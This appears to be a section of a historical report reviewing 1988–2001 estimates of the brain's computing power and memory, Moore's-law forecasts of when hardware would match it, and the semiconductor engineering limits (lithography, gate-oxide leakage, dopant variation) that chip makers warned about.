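Merkle's main contribution was to calculate how many signals the brain can afford. An impulse travels along a nerve fibre called an axon. Many axons have a fatty insulating sheath with a gap about every millimetre, known as a node of Ranvier, and the impulse jumps from each gap to the next. The membrane of the axon stores charge as a capacitor does, and every passing impulse discharges it and makes the cell recharge it. The energy for one jump is therefore that of a capacitor, ½CV², where C is the capacitance and V the voltage:

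- A small gap has an area of 30 square micrometres. At 1 microfarad per square centimetre, its capacitance is 3 × 10^-13 farads.
- The insulated stretch is 500 times longer but has about 250 times less capacitance for the same area, so it adds twice as much again. The total is 9 × 10^-13 farads.
- The voltage is about 0.11 volts, made up of 0.06 across the resting membrane and the equivalent of 0.05 from the difference in sodium concentration.
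- One jump therefore costs about 5 × 10^-15 joules.

The brain uses about 25 watts. Merkle assumed that at most 10 watts go into useful computation, which is enough for 2 × 10^15 jumps per second. He deliberately chose a small gap, since larger fibres and fibres without a sheath use more energy. He thought the result was an upper bound unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

To compare this with the synapse count, he had to know how many synapses an impulse reaches per millimetre. He couldn't find that in textbooks, so he estimated it from the speed of vision. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. Each synapse causes a delay of about a millisecond, so the signal passes at most 100 synapses in a row. In that time it travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and beyond. This gives one synapse per millimetre, and a total of about 2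 × 10^15 synapse operations per second.

This conversion is the least convincing part of the argument, because it follows a single path. A real axon branches and carries the same impulse to thousands of other synapses, so each millimetre could serve many synapses. But a separate calculation suggests that the answer is about right. Sandberg reports an estimate by the physicist Karlheinz Meier, who started from the energy a synapse uses, about 10^-14 joules per signal. Meier assumed that the brain has 10^15 synapses, each receiving about one signal per second. Together they would receive about 10^15 signals per second and use 10 of the brain's 20 watts.

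Merkle's allowance of 10 watts for impulses was probably too high. In the breakdown that Sandberg cites, impulses take only about 13 percent of the brain's energy, while neurons spend 28 percent maintaining their resting voltage. Thirteen percent of Merkle's 25 watts is about 3 watts, enough for some 6 × 10^14 jumps. His method also misses any computation that happens without impulses. Grobstein noted that of the five kinds of cell in the retina, only the ganglion cells fire impulses, so Merkle's calculation leaves out the work of the other four.

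Even a perfect energy budget would limit only the number of signals in the brain, and a computer may need far more or far fewer operations to do the same work. Sandberg's example is sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer almost no time. The person's brain uses billions of neurons throughout that hour, but this doesn't show how much computation sorting requires. Merkle's limit also depends on how the brain sends signals, unlike the physical limits that apply to every computer.

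Merkle's overall conclusion was that the brain's raw computing power lies between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second. The range combines additions in the retina with signals at synapses, and he acknowledged that an addition seems to be the more powerful operation. The table puts the estimates side by side and divides each by 10^11 neurons:

| Estimate | What it counts | Operations per second | Per neuron per second |
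|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | instructions to imitate the retina, scaled by neurons | 10^13 | 100 |
| Moravec, 1998 | instructions to imitate the retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | 1,000 |
| Merkle, from energy | one-millimetre jumps of an impulse | 2 × 10^15 | 20,000 |
| Merkle, from synapses | signals at synapses | 10^16 | 100,000 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | signals between columns of the cortex | 10^16 | 100,000 |
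| Bostrom, 1998 | bits arriving at synapses | 10^17 | 1 million |

### Memory

A computer that imitates the brain also needs enough memory, and estimates of how much varied even more. Merkle (1988) recounts in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* that the mathematician John von Neumann had arrived at 10^20 bits by counting all the impulses in a brain over a lifetime. Later estimates assumed that each synapse stores a few bits, so they varied with the synapse count, which ranged from 10^13 to 10^15. Moravec assumed 10^14 synapses with one byte each, or 100 million megabytes.

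Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research (not the physicist Rolf Landauer, known for the energy cost of erasing a bit), estimated how much people remember. He used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and took a test minutes or days later. The tests included true-or-false and multiple-choice questions so that even vague memories would count. Often a second group answered the same questions without having seen the material, which showed how many answers people could guess. Landauer divided the information retained by the time spent learning it and got about two bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, that comes to somewhat more than 10^9 bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

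This is hundreds of thousands of times less than Moravec's figure. Landauer didn't measure skills such as riding a bicycle, or the short-term memory used in thinking, and two bits per second seems too low to cover everything a child learns by looking at the world. Still, the gap shows that an estimate based on counting the brain's components can far exceed what the brain has been shown to do with them. Merkle concluded, optimistically, that a machine with human abilities might need little more hardware than existed in 1988, if people knew how to organise it.

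Moravec estimated that the brain had 100 million MIPS of computing power and 100 million megabytes of memory. He took the match between the two figures as support for his estimate, because computers had always tended to have about one megabyte of memory per MIPS. For example, the original Macintosh of 1984 had half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, and it seemed fast but could run only small programs. The last model with the same speed had four megabytes and seemed intolerably slow. But this ratio reflects how long people are willing to wait for a computer, as Moravec more or less said, so there is no obvious reason for neurons to follow it. If Bostrom's estimate of 10^17 ops is right, the two figures no longer match.

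Bostrom concluded that memory would not be the main obstacle. A synapse stores about one byte but carries 100 signals per second, so simulating it requires much more speed relative to memory than ordinary computers provide. More efficient programs might reduce the speed required by a factor of a thousand, and memory could then become the larger problem. But he expected such programs to save memory as well.

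### The Deep Blue cross-check

Moravec also tested his figure against the chess computer Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions per second. Programs on ordinary computers used 16,000 instructions to examine one position, so he rated Deep Blue's chess computation as equivalent to 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second, or about 3 million MIPS. This is about 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov, the world champion, were about equally strong. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov, as probably the best player ever, could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and he concluded that this comparison supported his estimate from the retina.

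The argument is circular because Moravec had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. He got 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's speed by the estimate he was trying to test. The same match implies an efficiency of about 1/30,000 if the brain does 10^17 operations per second, and about a third if it does 10^13, so Kasparov's play isn't evidence for any one of these estimates over the others.

Moravec's own figures imply that the efficiency can vary widely. He put a person's ability to do general-purpose calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction per second. Given his estimate of the brain's computing power, people therefore do arithmetic with an efficiency below 1 in 100 trillion. The brain is presumably much better suited to chess than to arithmetic, but without a theory of how people play chess, 1/30 is a guess. The comparison also assumes that Kasparov's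 brain and Deep Blue were doing similar work. If McCarthy was right that chess machines used computation in place of understanding, Deep Blue's speed reflects how much computation its method needed, and a better program could have played as well on a slower machine.

The systems architect Dan Clemmensen, another contributor to the peer commentary, took the 3 million MIPS more literally. He guessed that each of Deep Blue's 256 chess circuits would fit on a $20 reprogrammable chip, so less than $6,000 of extra hardware could make a good desktop computer equivalent to Deep Blue. Since the chips could be reprogrammed for other tasks, he concluded that the hardware for human-level AI might already exist. But Deep Blue's rating depended on circuits that matched the structure of a chessboard. Other tasks would gain as much only if they suited the chips equally well, and Clemmensen had no such design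 for vision or language. Moravec answered that special hardware had uses, though general-purpose processors often caught up with it.

### The single-neuron objection

In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine That Thinks". Vinge (1993) reports in *Technological Singularity* that participants generally agreed that minds can exist without biological brains and that algorithms are central to them, but disagreed about the brain's computing power. Most accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within three orders of magnitude of it. Another minority suspected that a single neuron computes far more than most people assumed, in which case the computers of 1992 could be ten orders of magnitude short.

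Vinge didn't translate this into operations per second, but a rough calculation shows how extreme the last view is. If the largest computers of 1992 did about 10^11 operations per second, a gap of three orders of magnitude means that the brain does 10^14 and each neuron 1,000, as Moravec estimated. A gap of ten orders of magnitude means that the brain does 10^21 and each neuron ten billion, which is ten times as many as a supercomputer of 1990 did by Moravec's figures.

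There are reasons to think that neurons do more than add up their inputs. A neuron receives signals on a branching structure called the dendritic tree. *Re: Volume of Human-Equivalent Intelligence*, a 1999 post to the Extropians mailing list, raises the possibility that signals on these branches multiply one another as well as adding up, which a simple count of synapses would miss. Bostrom also noted that whether inputs make a neuron fire can depend on exactly when they arrive. He thought that steps of one millisecond would capture this for nearly all purposes. That would raise his estimate tenfold, but he left it unchanged because the other numbers in it were probably too high.

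The computation needed to simulate neurons gives a better sense of what the objection requires. Sandberg's later essay puts the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a detailed description of the electrical currents in a neuron, at about 1,200 operations per millisecond for each neuron. For 10^11 neurons, that is about 10^17 operations per second, the same as Bostrom's upper bound. A simplified model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 operations per millisecond, which reduces the total to about 10^15. Reaching 10^21 would require running the detailed model separately for each of a neuron's roughly 8,000 synapses. The pessimists at the workshop may have been thinking of other processes inside the cell, but their figure implies that intelligence depends on about this level of detail.

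Bostrom thought an intelligent machine probably would not need to simulate neurons in full detail. Neuroscientists can spend unlimited computing time on one neuron, he wrote, because they want to reproduce its chemistry and electrical activity. An intelligent machine has to reproduce only the behaviour that affects the rest of the network. He admitted that nobody knew how much detail that would require.

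The retina provides some evidence for Moravec's position. If each of its 100 million neurons did ten billion operations per second, the whole retina would do 10^18, yet Moravec's programs reproduced its known output with 10^9. Either the retina wastes almost all of its computing power, or it does a great deal that nobody had noticed, or its neurons are much simpler than that figure implies. This doesn't settle the matter for the cortex, whose neurons are larger and have more connections, but the burden of proof seems to lie with those who think each neuron is as powerful as a supercomputer.

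Grobstein reached a high figure more crudely. "For fun", he multiplied 10^12 neurons by a million instructions per second each, which gives 10^18 ops. (He wrote 10^18 MIPS, which is a million times more.) A million signals per second is a thousand times the maximum that Moravec gave for a neuron, so the figure deserves little weight. His better point was that a serial computer would need extra instructions to imitate the brain's neurons, which all work at once and have highly organised connections, and he knew of no way to estimate how many.

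### Donaldson's challenge to Merkle

Merkle posted his energy paper online in June 1989, before it appeared in print, and Thomas Donaldson, a member of a cryonics mailing list, replied. Donaldson thought the estimate might be wrong by as much as a factor of ten but called that "trivia". He asked what significance such a number had, since a computer's speed depends on the problem it was designed for and no single figure for computing power can show which machine is better. He also argued that nobody could work out from the figure what software to write or how to connect the parts.

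In *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits* (1989), Merkle granted that hardware needs both software and a suitable design, but he expected people to solve both problems. With instruments that could image a brain in molecular detail, engineers could work out what each small region does, build an equivalent, and connect the pieces in the same pattern without understanding how the whole brain works. He also argued that the brain sets a minimum for what such hardware could do, because a machine built specifically for the problems a brain solves, with a million times its raw capacity, could solve them a million times faster or solve a million of them at once.

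This answers Donaldson's point about benchmarks if the machine's designers can copy whatever makes the brain good at its tasks. Merkle stated this condition himself ("Assuming I can peek at your design and steal the good ideas you use") and was confident that people would eventually be able to copy the brain's good ideas. They couldn't do so in 1989, and his estimate didn't indicate when they would be able to.

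## 1993–2000: dates obtained by extending Moore's law

With an estimate of the brain's computing power, a forecaster needs only a starting point and a doubling time to calculate when computers will match it. If a computer in year T does C operations per second, matching the brain takes R, and speed doubles every D years, then

arrival year = T + D × log₂(R / C)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings still needed. A computer that is 64 times too slow needs six doublings, because 2⁶ = 64. Between 1993 and 2001, several forecasters used this method or a similar one, and nearly all their dates for strong AI, or for the hardware it needs, fell between 2004 and 2030.

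### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom showed his working more fully than the others. He started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, at 1.5 × 10^12 ops, and took 10^14 and 10^17 ops as the lower and upper estimates for the brain. The computer therefore had to become either 67 or 67,000 times faster. The formula gives these dates:

| Speed needed | Doublings | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Published range |
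|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 ops | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004–2008 |
| 10^17 ops | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2015–2024 |

His published dates are up to two years later than those the formula gives. He may have rounded the starting speed down to 1 teraops, which would explain most of the difference. Even two years is trivial compared with a thousandfold uncertainty about the brain.

The dates are for the world's best supercomputer, which AI researchers would probably not be allowed to use. Bostrom thought they might have to wait up to ten more years for an equally fast machine. At the doubling times he used, a ten-year lag would leave AI laboratories with between a hundredth and a thousandth of the computing power of the best-funded users.

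Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, used a more cautious doubling time of two years and still concluded that supercomputers would reach the upper estimate, 10^17 ops, before 2019. The fastest computer of 2000 did about 10^13 ops, and doubling every two years from there would reach 10^17 in about 2027. He got a date about eight years earlier by starting from Blue Gene, a computer that IBM was planning for 2005 and that was supposed to exceed 10^15 ops. His forecast therefore depended on IBM delivering what it had announced, which required speed to double every nine months between 2000 and 2005.

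### Errors in the requirement and errors in the trend

In the first version of his paper, Bostrom (1997) wrote that underestimating the speed needed by a factor of ten would delay the date by three years. He later changed this to three to five years, a range that covers both of his doubling times.

Estimates from the 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines are a more severe test, because they differed by seven orders of magnitude. If the largest computers were three orders of magnitude short of the brain, as one minority thought, they would catch up in about 2002, 2007 or 2012, at doubling times of 12, 18 and 24 months. If they were ten orders short, as the other minority suspected, they would do so in about 2025, 2042 or 2058. An error of a factor of ten million therefore delays the date by 23 to 46 years, which is a long time but surprisingly short for an error of that size.

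Vinge, who reported the workshop, thought instead that if single neurons were as powerful as the high estimate implied, computers might never match the brain, and hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s. He reasoned that designing better computers would eventually require automating the design work, which the machines wouldn't be intelligent enough to do. On this view, the doubling time depends on progress in AI, although the formula treats the two as independent, and a high hardware requirement could itself end the growth.

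An end to growth upsets a forecast far more than a wrong estimate for the brain does. Suppose that speed doubles every 18 months from Bostrom's starting point and then stops improving at the end of 2012. The fastest computer then does 1.5 × 10^15 ops, which is fifteen times his lower estimate for the brain, so the forecast based on that estimate still holds easily. But it is only about 1/65 of his upper estimate, and waiting longer will not help. Connecting 65 such computers could still make up the difference, if the work divides well among them and there is money to buy them. A requirement as high as 10^21 ops would take well over half a million.

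### Which computer, and who pays for it?

The formula can also include a budget if C is the money available multiplied by the operations per second that a dollar buys. A budget ten times smaller then delays the date as much as a brain ten times faster. Differences in budget explain most of the gap between forecasts that otherwise agree.

Moravec expected supercomputers to have more than enough power to match the brain by about 2008, but he didn't expect anyone to use them for strong AI. They cost tens of millions of dollars and were needed for scientific work that no other machines could do. "Why tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human", he asked, when millions of real humans were available for much less? He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

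A budget of $20 million is 20,000 times as large as one of $1,000, a difference of 14.3 doublings. A $1,000 machine therefore matches a $20 million supercomputer 14 years later if computing power per dollar doubles every year, 21 years later if it doubles every 18 months, and 29 years later if it doubles every two years. This difference in budget explains the gap of roughly twenty years between Bostrom's early dates and Moravec's, although both used 10^14 ops for the brain.

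Moravec's date also fits an extrapolation from the personal computers of 1997, which ran at about 100 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS required a millionfold speedup, or about 20 doublings, which would take until 2017 at 12 months per doubling or 2027 at 18 months. Moravec believed the doubling time had already fallen to 12 months, so a date in the 2020s left him some margin. He also expected existing manufacturing techniques to produce chips of over 100,000 MIPS within about a decade. Ten more doublings would then reach 100 million MIPS by about 2028, even at two years each.

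Moravec's economic argument is weaker than his arithmetic. He pointed out that a robot's program needs training only once and can then be copied, and he imagined factories training such programs on supercomputers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer inside a robot. If a company can copy one trained program into a million robots, it should compare the price of the supercomputer with the wages of a million people. So an expensive machine could be worth using for strong AI long before a $1,000 computer was fast enough to run the trained program.

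In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year predictions for thirty years. He did not specify a computer or a budget. He thought this intelligence might come from AI, from computer networks or from closer links between people and computers. He called its arrival the Singularity because he thought the old ways of predicting the future would fail beyond it.

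Vinge based this range on the steady growth of hardware but published no calculation. It is close to the range given by most of the workshop's participants, who thought that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years (2002 to 2032). But Vinge also argued that strong AI would need hardware substantially more powerful than the brain, because programmers would make many false starts. If "substantially" means a hundred times, computers that doubled in power every 18 months would take about ten years to get there after matching the brain. They would then have had to match it by about 2020 to meet his 2030 limit.

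### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil was the most confident that growth would continue. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), he plotted how much computing speed $1,000, adjusted for inflation, would buy for 49 well-known calculators and computers of the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year. Moravec had found a similar acceleration and thought the doubling time might shrink further.

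According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critique of Kurzweil, he has repeatedly given 2029 as the date for an AI that can do everything a human being can, and 2045 as the date for the Singularity. The hardware side of the first date can be checked using his claim that computers were gaining one MIPS per $1,000 every day. If a year's gain of 365 MIPS doubles the total, then $1,000 bought about 365 MIPS at the start of 2001. At one doubling a year, it would buy 10^14 ops in 2019 and 10^17 in 2029. If Kurzweil was right about the trend, a $1,000 computer would reach even Bostrom's upper estimate by 2029.

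The formula applies only if the doubling time is constant. Kurzweil's figures imply that it halved in roughly forty years, from two years around 1958 to one year in 2001. If it keeps halving at that rate, the 28 doublings needed to reach 10^17 take about 23 years instead of 28. This reduction of about 5 years is smaller than the 14-year difference between using 12 and 18 months as the current doubling time.

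Kurzweil's explanation for the yearly doubling contains an error. He reasoned that every 24 months twice as many transistors fit on a chip and the circuits run twice as fast because electrons have less far to travel, so computing power quadruples. But doubling the components in the same area shortens the distances by a factor of only 1.4. If speed rises in proportion, computing power grows 2.8 times in 24 months and doubles every 16 months. His data on the 49 machines could still be right, but then something besides smaller transistors must have contributed to the growth.

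### The 1998 debate on Vinge's timing

Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's ideas for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, because he thought earlier conversations had wandered too much to test them properly. Thirteen commented, Vinge replied, and they continued the argument on the Extropians mailing list for two weeks in September. Much of it concerned how quickly the world would change after superhuman intelligence arrived. That question also bears on the earlier dates, because both Vinge and Kurzweil expected better computers to speed up the design of the next ones.

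Hanson doubted that more capable computers would accelerate Moore's law. He observed that computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without accelerating it, because design tasks had become harder at the same time. Moravec, by contrast, reported that workstations had taken over much of the design work, that the time to bring a new generation of computers to market had fallen from two years to under nine months, and that the doubling time had shrunk too. The disagreement is partly about which version of Moore's law to use. Tuomi's later figures for transistors on Intel's processors show growth slowing, while Moravec was measuring computing power per dollar.

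*Singularity* (Hanson, 1998) then questioned the link between faster processors and faster progress. Hanson argued that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years although human brains had not become any faster, and that a century of much faster calculating machines had not raised economic growth by much. Even if progress did depend on processor speed, he added, Vinge's timing could not be derived without knowing how strong the dependence was. Hal Finney, another participant, answered that computers might have been too weak to matter so far, and that their total power would exceed that of all human brains within a few decades. Hanson replied that this might make the economy double every two years, but he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

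In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) extended a different trend, the growth of the world economy since 10,000 BC. In his model, people's reluctance to postpone consumption normally limits investment, but a sufficiently productive technology could push the economy into a much faster mode of growth, in which only the world's existing wealth limits investment. Historical trends put this change around 2150. The model does not predict when computers will match the brain, so it doesn't contradict Moravec's date for the hardware. But a forecaster who expects strong AI to transform the economy can get a date more than a century later by extending economic growth instead of computing speed.

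Vinge conceded some doubt about whether his prediction would come true but did not defend his dates in detail. In September 1998, he ranked as the second most likely outcome that no Singularity would happen, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of large programs. Hanson concluded that the timing was Vinge's opinion and not part of the concept they had been trying to test.

### Exponentials and S-curves

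Another objection from the 1998 debate applies to every forecast of this kind. Growth that looks exponential is often the first part of an S-curve, which later slows and flattens out. Alexander Chislenko, one of the commenters, recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. Forecasters had extended the growth of population and then of energy use, and both had slowed. They turned next to expansion into space and, before that had time to slow, to computer memory and speed. Chislenko suspected that people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak.

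Forecasters can hardly detect this in advance from past data. In the simplest S-curve, the logistic, a quantity that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is only 10 percent below the exponential it has been following. Computers of the same year differed from one another by more than that, so a chart of their speeds would not reveal the slowdown. If the doubling time starts at 18 months, the quantity climbs from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling in less than ten years. Even with a century of excellent data, a forecaster in 1997 could therefore have failed to see that the trend would end in a decade.

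Kurzweil accepted that individual technologies follow such curves. He predicted that Moore's law, meaning the shrinking of transistors on a flat chip, would end by 2019, when their features would be only a few atoms wide. But he counted it as the fifth technology to sustain the growth of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and concluded that "Each time one paradigm runs out of steam, another picks up the pace". *The future of accelerating intelligence* (Kurzweil, 2002) names three-dimensional circuits as the sixth. Moravec also expected growth to outlast conventional transistors, through components that exploit the wave behaviour of electrons.

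This is a reasonable answer to anyone who infers from the limits of one device that computing progress will end, but it is weaker support for a date. Five technologies provide only four changeovers, and nothing guarantees that the next one will be ready on time. In the 1998 debate, Sandberg considered what would happen if the industry needed components a few nanometres (billionths of a metre) in size by 2020 but couldn't make them until 2030. Companies might lower their expectations and write more efficient software, or use large numbers of processors in parallel, and by 2030 the industry might have moved in another direction. Even if growth resumed after the pause, strong AI would arrive ten years late. Underestimating the brain's computing power a hundredfold would cause the same delay if computing power doubled every 18 months.

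The likelihood of such a pause depends on what drives the trend. Randy Isaac, head of basic science at IBM, described Moore's law as "a set of industry expectations and goals", whereas Kurzweil saw it as one case of a general process in which each technology helps people to develop the next. If Isaac was right, growth could end when companies stop believing in it or can no longer pay for it. Bostrom leaned towards Isaac's explanation in 2000, when he called Moore's law "merely an observed regularity" that could in principle stop at any time, though he took some comfort from chip makers' use of it to plan their products.

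Bostrom had drawn the most careful conclusion in his earlier paper, that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or 2012. Computers might well keep improving after that, but a forecaster would have to study what was physically possible, and such a study can't establish when anyone will build it. Both of his dates for 10^14 ops fall within that limit, but his dates for 10^17 ops, 2015 and 2024, fall after it, so by his own standard they needed evidence other than the trend.

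Software might also lag even if hardware improved as forecast. In slides for a talk, Vinge (2005) agreed that the overall trend in hardware is built from the curves of individual technologies, but he suggested that software might improve only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount to what programs can do, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in the abilities of programs.

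## 1995–2001: the engineering limits chip makers expected, and what became of them

Forecasts of strong AI in the 2010s or 2020s depended on chips continuing to improve for decades. Many chip engineers doubted that they would. Between 1995 and 2001 these engineers published detailed lists of obstacles, often with sizes and dates, so their warnings can be checked.

### The false alarm of the mid-1970s

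Engineers had issued similar warnings twenty years earlier. By Moravec's account, chips of the mid-1970s held about ten thousand components, their finest details were approaching 3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that the end was near. The problems and the later solutions in his account pair up roughly like this:

| Expected problem | Solution |
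|---|---|
| Details almost as small as the wavelength of the light that printed them | Light of a shorter wavelength |
| So few impurity atoms per component that components would differ at random | A more precise way of implanting the atoms |
| Strong electric fields that made atoms creep through the crystal | Lower voltages |
| Interference between neighbouring wires | Better insulators and shielding |
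| Too much heat | More efficient transistors, better heat sinks |
| Too many external connections to fit | Denser patterns of pins |
| Radiation that erased small memory cells | Packaging without radioactive material |

Moravec added that most of these solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, but that the engineers who wrote the warnings were busy perfecting established processes and had barely noticed them. When the need became urgent, companies put enormous resources into turning the laboratory versions into products.

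At least two of the warnings were also premature. The lamps of the time produced light with a wavelength of about 0.4 micrometres, so a 3-micrometre detail was still about seven times the wavelength, although Moravec calls it "barely larger". A transistor of that size had roughly ten thousand impurity atoms under its control electrode. A number that large varies randomly by about 1 percent, which a designer can easily tolerate. Both problems became serious only when transistors were much smaller.

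### The red brick wall

The worries returned in 1996, when, according to Moravec, magazines and newspapers suggested that progress in electronics might end in about a decade. In 1999 Paul Packan of Intel published a warning in *Science*. The Register, in *Intel admits founder's Law on its last legs*, found it curious that somebody from Moore's own company would admit the problem, but noted that earlier predictions of a standstill had proved false. *Nature* also published a commentary, *The end of the road for silicon?* (Schulz, 1999).

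The most thorough warnings came from the industry's own planning document. The American semiconductor industry drew up a shared roadmap in 1992, and Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998. The roadmap listed the requirements chips would have to meet in each of the next fifteen years to keep pace with Moore's law, and marked each one by colour. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow that they knew of one, and red that nobody knew how to manufacture what was required. In the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 1999), so many requirements turned red at about the same date that people began to speak of a "red brick wall". The industry expected to reach it by 2005, with transistor generations of about 100 nanometres. The next full edition (ITRS, 2001), to which 839 experts contributed, concluded that chip makers might reach it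 as early as 2003.

The point beyond which experts warned that they didn't know how to keep shrinking chips had moved closer, partly because the industry now planned to shrink them sooner. According to Semiconductor Digest (2001), memory chips with details of 70 nanometres were scheduled for 2008 and 35 nanometres for 2014 in the 1999 edition of the industry's roadmap, whereas the 2001 edition had 65 nanometres scheduled for 2007 and 32 nanometres for 2013.

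A red entry meant only that no solution was known. The 2001 ITRS distinguished red targets that the industry would eventually reach, perhaps late, from those it would never reach, either because progress would end or because a different design would make the target irrelevant. Its tables did not show which targets were which. Kahng (2002), a computer scientist who worked on the roadmap, also defined a red brick in his slides as something that requires billions of dollars of research. Semiconductor Digest noted that earlier editions had contained red entries too, but further in the future. In this report's terms, the wall was a collection of separate engineering limits.

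### Light too coarse to print with

Manufacturers print a chip's pattern by shining light through a mask and a lens onto a wafer, a disc of silicon covered with a light-sensitive coating. This is called lithography. Because light spreads out as it passes through small openings, the finest pattern of parallel lines it can print is limited:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of adjacent lines. λ is the wavelength. NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects and cannot exceed 1 in air. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

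In 1996, according to Moravec, the press worried that details were reaching 0.1 micrometres, "the wavelength of the sculpting ultraviolet light". The best factories in fact used a wavelength of 0.248 micrometres, and soon moved to 0.193 micrometres (193 nanometres). Chip makers then printed details smaller than the wavelength by distorting the mask so that the blurred image came out in the right shape. This brought k₁ down towards its minimum of 0.25. The best lenses in air had a numerical aperture (NA) of about 0.93, so the finest detail 193-nanometre light could print was 0.25 × 193 / 0.93, or 52 nanometres, which was too coarse for the 45 nanometres that the 2001 schedule required in 2010.

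The obvious next step was 157-nanometre light, which would have lowered the limit to about 42 nanometres. Semiconductor Digest said its main attraction was that it could be used at atmospheric pressure. It never went into production, because manufacturers found it cheaper to put a film of water between the lens and the wafer. This raised the numerical aperture to 1.35 and lowered the limit for 193-nanometre light to 36 nanometres. To print smaller features, they exposed the wafer two or more times with shifted patterns, and each extra step added cost and a chance of misalignment.

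Extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, replaced much of this in the most advanced factories from 2019. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even with an NA of only 0.33, its limit is about 10 nanometres. Chip makers had hoped to have it more than a decade earlier. The warning that ordinary ultraviolet light would reach its limit was correct, but 193-nanometre light lasted far longer than the engineers expected, so the delay did less damage than it might have.

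### A gate oxide a few atoms thick

A transistor's control electrode, the gate, is separated from the silicon beneath it by a thin insulating layer. For decades this layer was silicon dioxide, the gate oxide. The gate and the silicon act as the two plates of a capacitor, and the gate controls the current better when the capacitance is high. For each unit of area,

capacitance = κ × ε₀ / thickness

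where ε₀ is a constant of nature and κ, the dielectric constant, is a property of the insulator. Silicon dioxide has a κ of 3.9. As transistors shrank, designers had to make the layer thinner to keep control of the current, and by 2001 it was less than 2 nanometres thick.

At that thickness electrons tunnel through the insulator, a quantum effect in which a particle crosses a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb over. As a rule of thumb, the leakage through silicon dioxide rises about tenfold for every 0.2 nanometres removed, so a layer of 1.2 nanometres leaks some ten thousand times as much as one of 2 nanometres. David Muller and colleagues, whose measurements Schulz discussed in *Nature*, found that the layer must be at least 0.7 nanometres thick, or four silicon atoms across, because the silicon on either side affects the whole of a thinner layer and it no longer insulates properly.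 With the manufacturing methods of the time, the thinnest usable layer was 1.2 nanometres.

The 1999 ITRS called gate leakage the highest-risk problem in its part of the manufacturing process. Its contributors proposed an insulator with a higher κ, because such a layer can be thicker and still give the same capacitance. Hafnium dioxide has a κ of about 20, so 5 nanometres of it give about the same capacitance as 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide. But the 110-nanometre generation, which was expected to need the new material, was due in 2004, and the contributors thought that left exceedingly little time. By 2001 they expected to need it around 2005, first in low-power chips for portable devices. They also expected to replace the gate itself, because its usual material, silicon with added impurities, would cancel out much of the improvement.

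Before Intel introduced hafnium-based insulators and metal gates in ordinary processors in 2007, companies had more or less stopped thinning the oxide and had stretched the silicon crystal slightly so that charge could move through it faster. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, an online forum comment that reviews the technical literature, traces the work on new insulators back to the mid-1990s. It also cites a 1995 paper by Davari, Dennard and Shahidi, which concluded that tunnelling would cause little trouble until 2004. The commenter had the impression that the problem had been very easy to foresee, but that solving it took extensive tinkering with unpredictable results.

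Engineers understood the leakage problem well but did not know whether it would stop them. This seems to be because they could calculate the leakage from quantum mechanics, but had to find out by experiment whether a particular hafnium compound would survive the heat of a chip factory and form a clean boundary with silicon.

### Counting dopant atoms

Pure silicon conducts electricity poorly, so manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants. The number of dopant atoms under the gate helps determine the threshold voltage, at which the transistor switches on. The atoms land at random, so if a region contains *N* of them on average, the actual number varies between transistors by about √*N*, which is 1 / √*N* of the average. This variation is 1 percent with ten thousand atoms and 10 percent with a hundred.

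The Register said Packan's warning concerned transistors made of fewer than 100 atoms, a figure that makes sense only for dopants. A cube of silicon 50 nanometres on a side contains about six million atoms, of which about 125 are dopants at a typical concentration of 10^18 per cubic centimetre. Halving the cube's side reduces the number of dopants to about 16, which varies randomly by about 25 percent from cube to cube.

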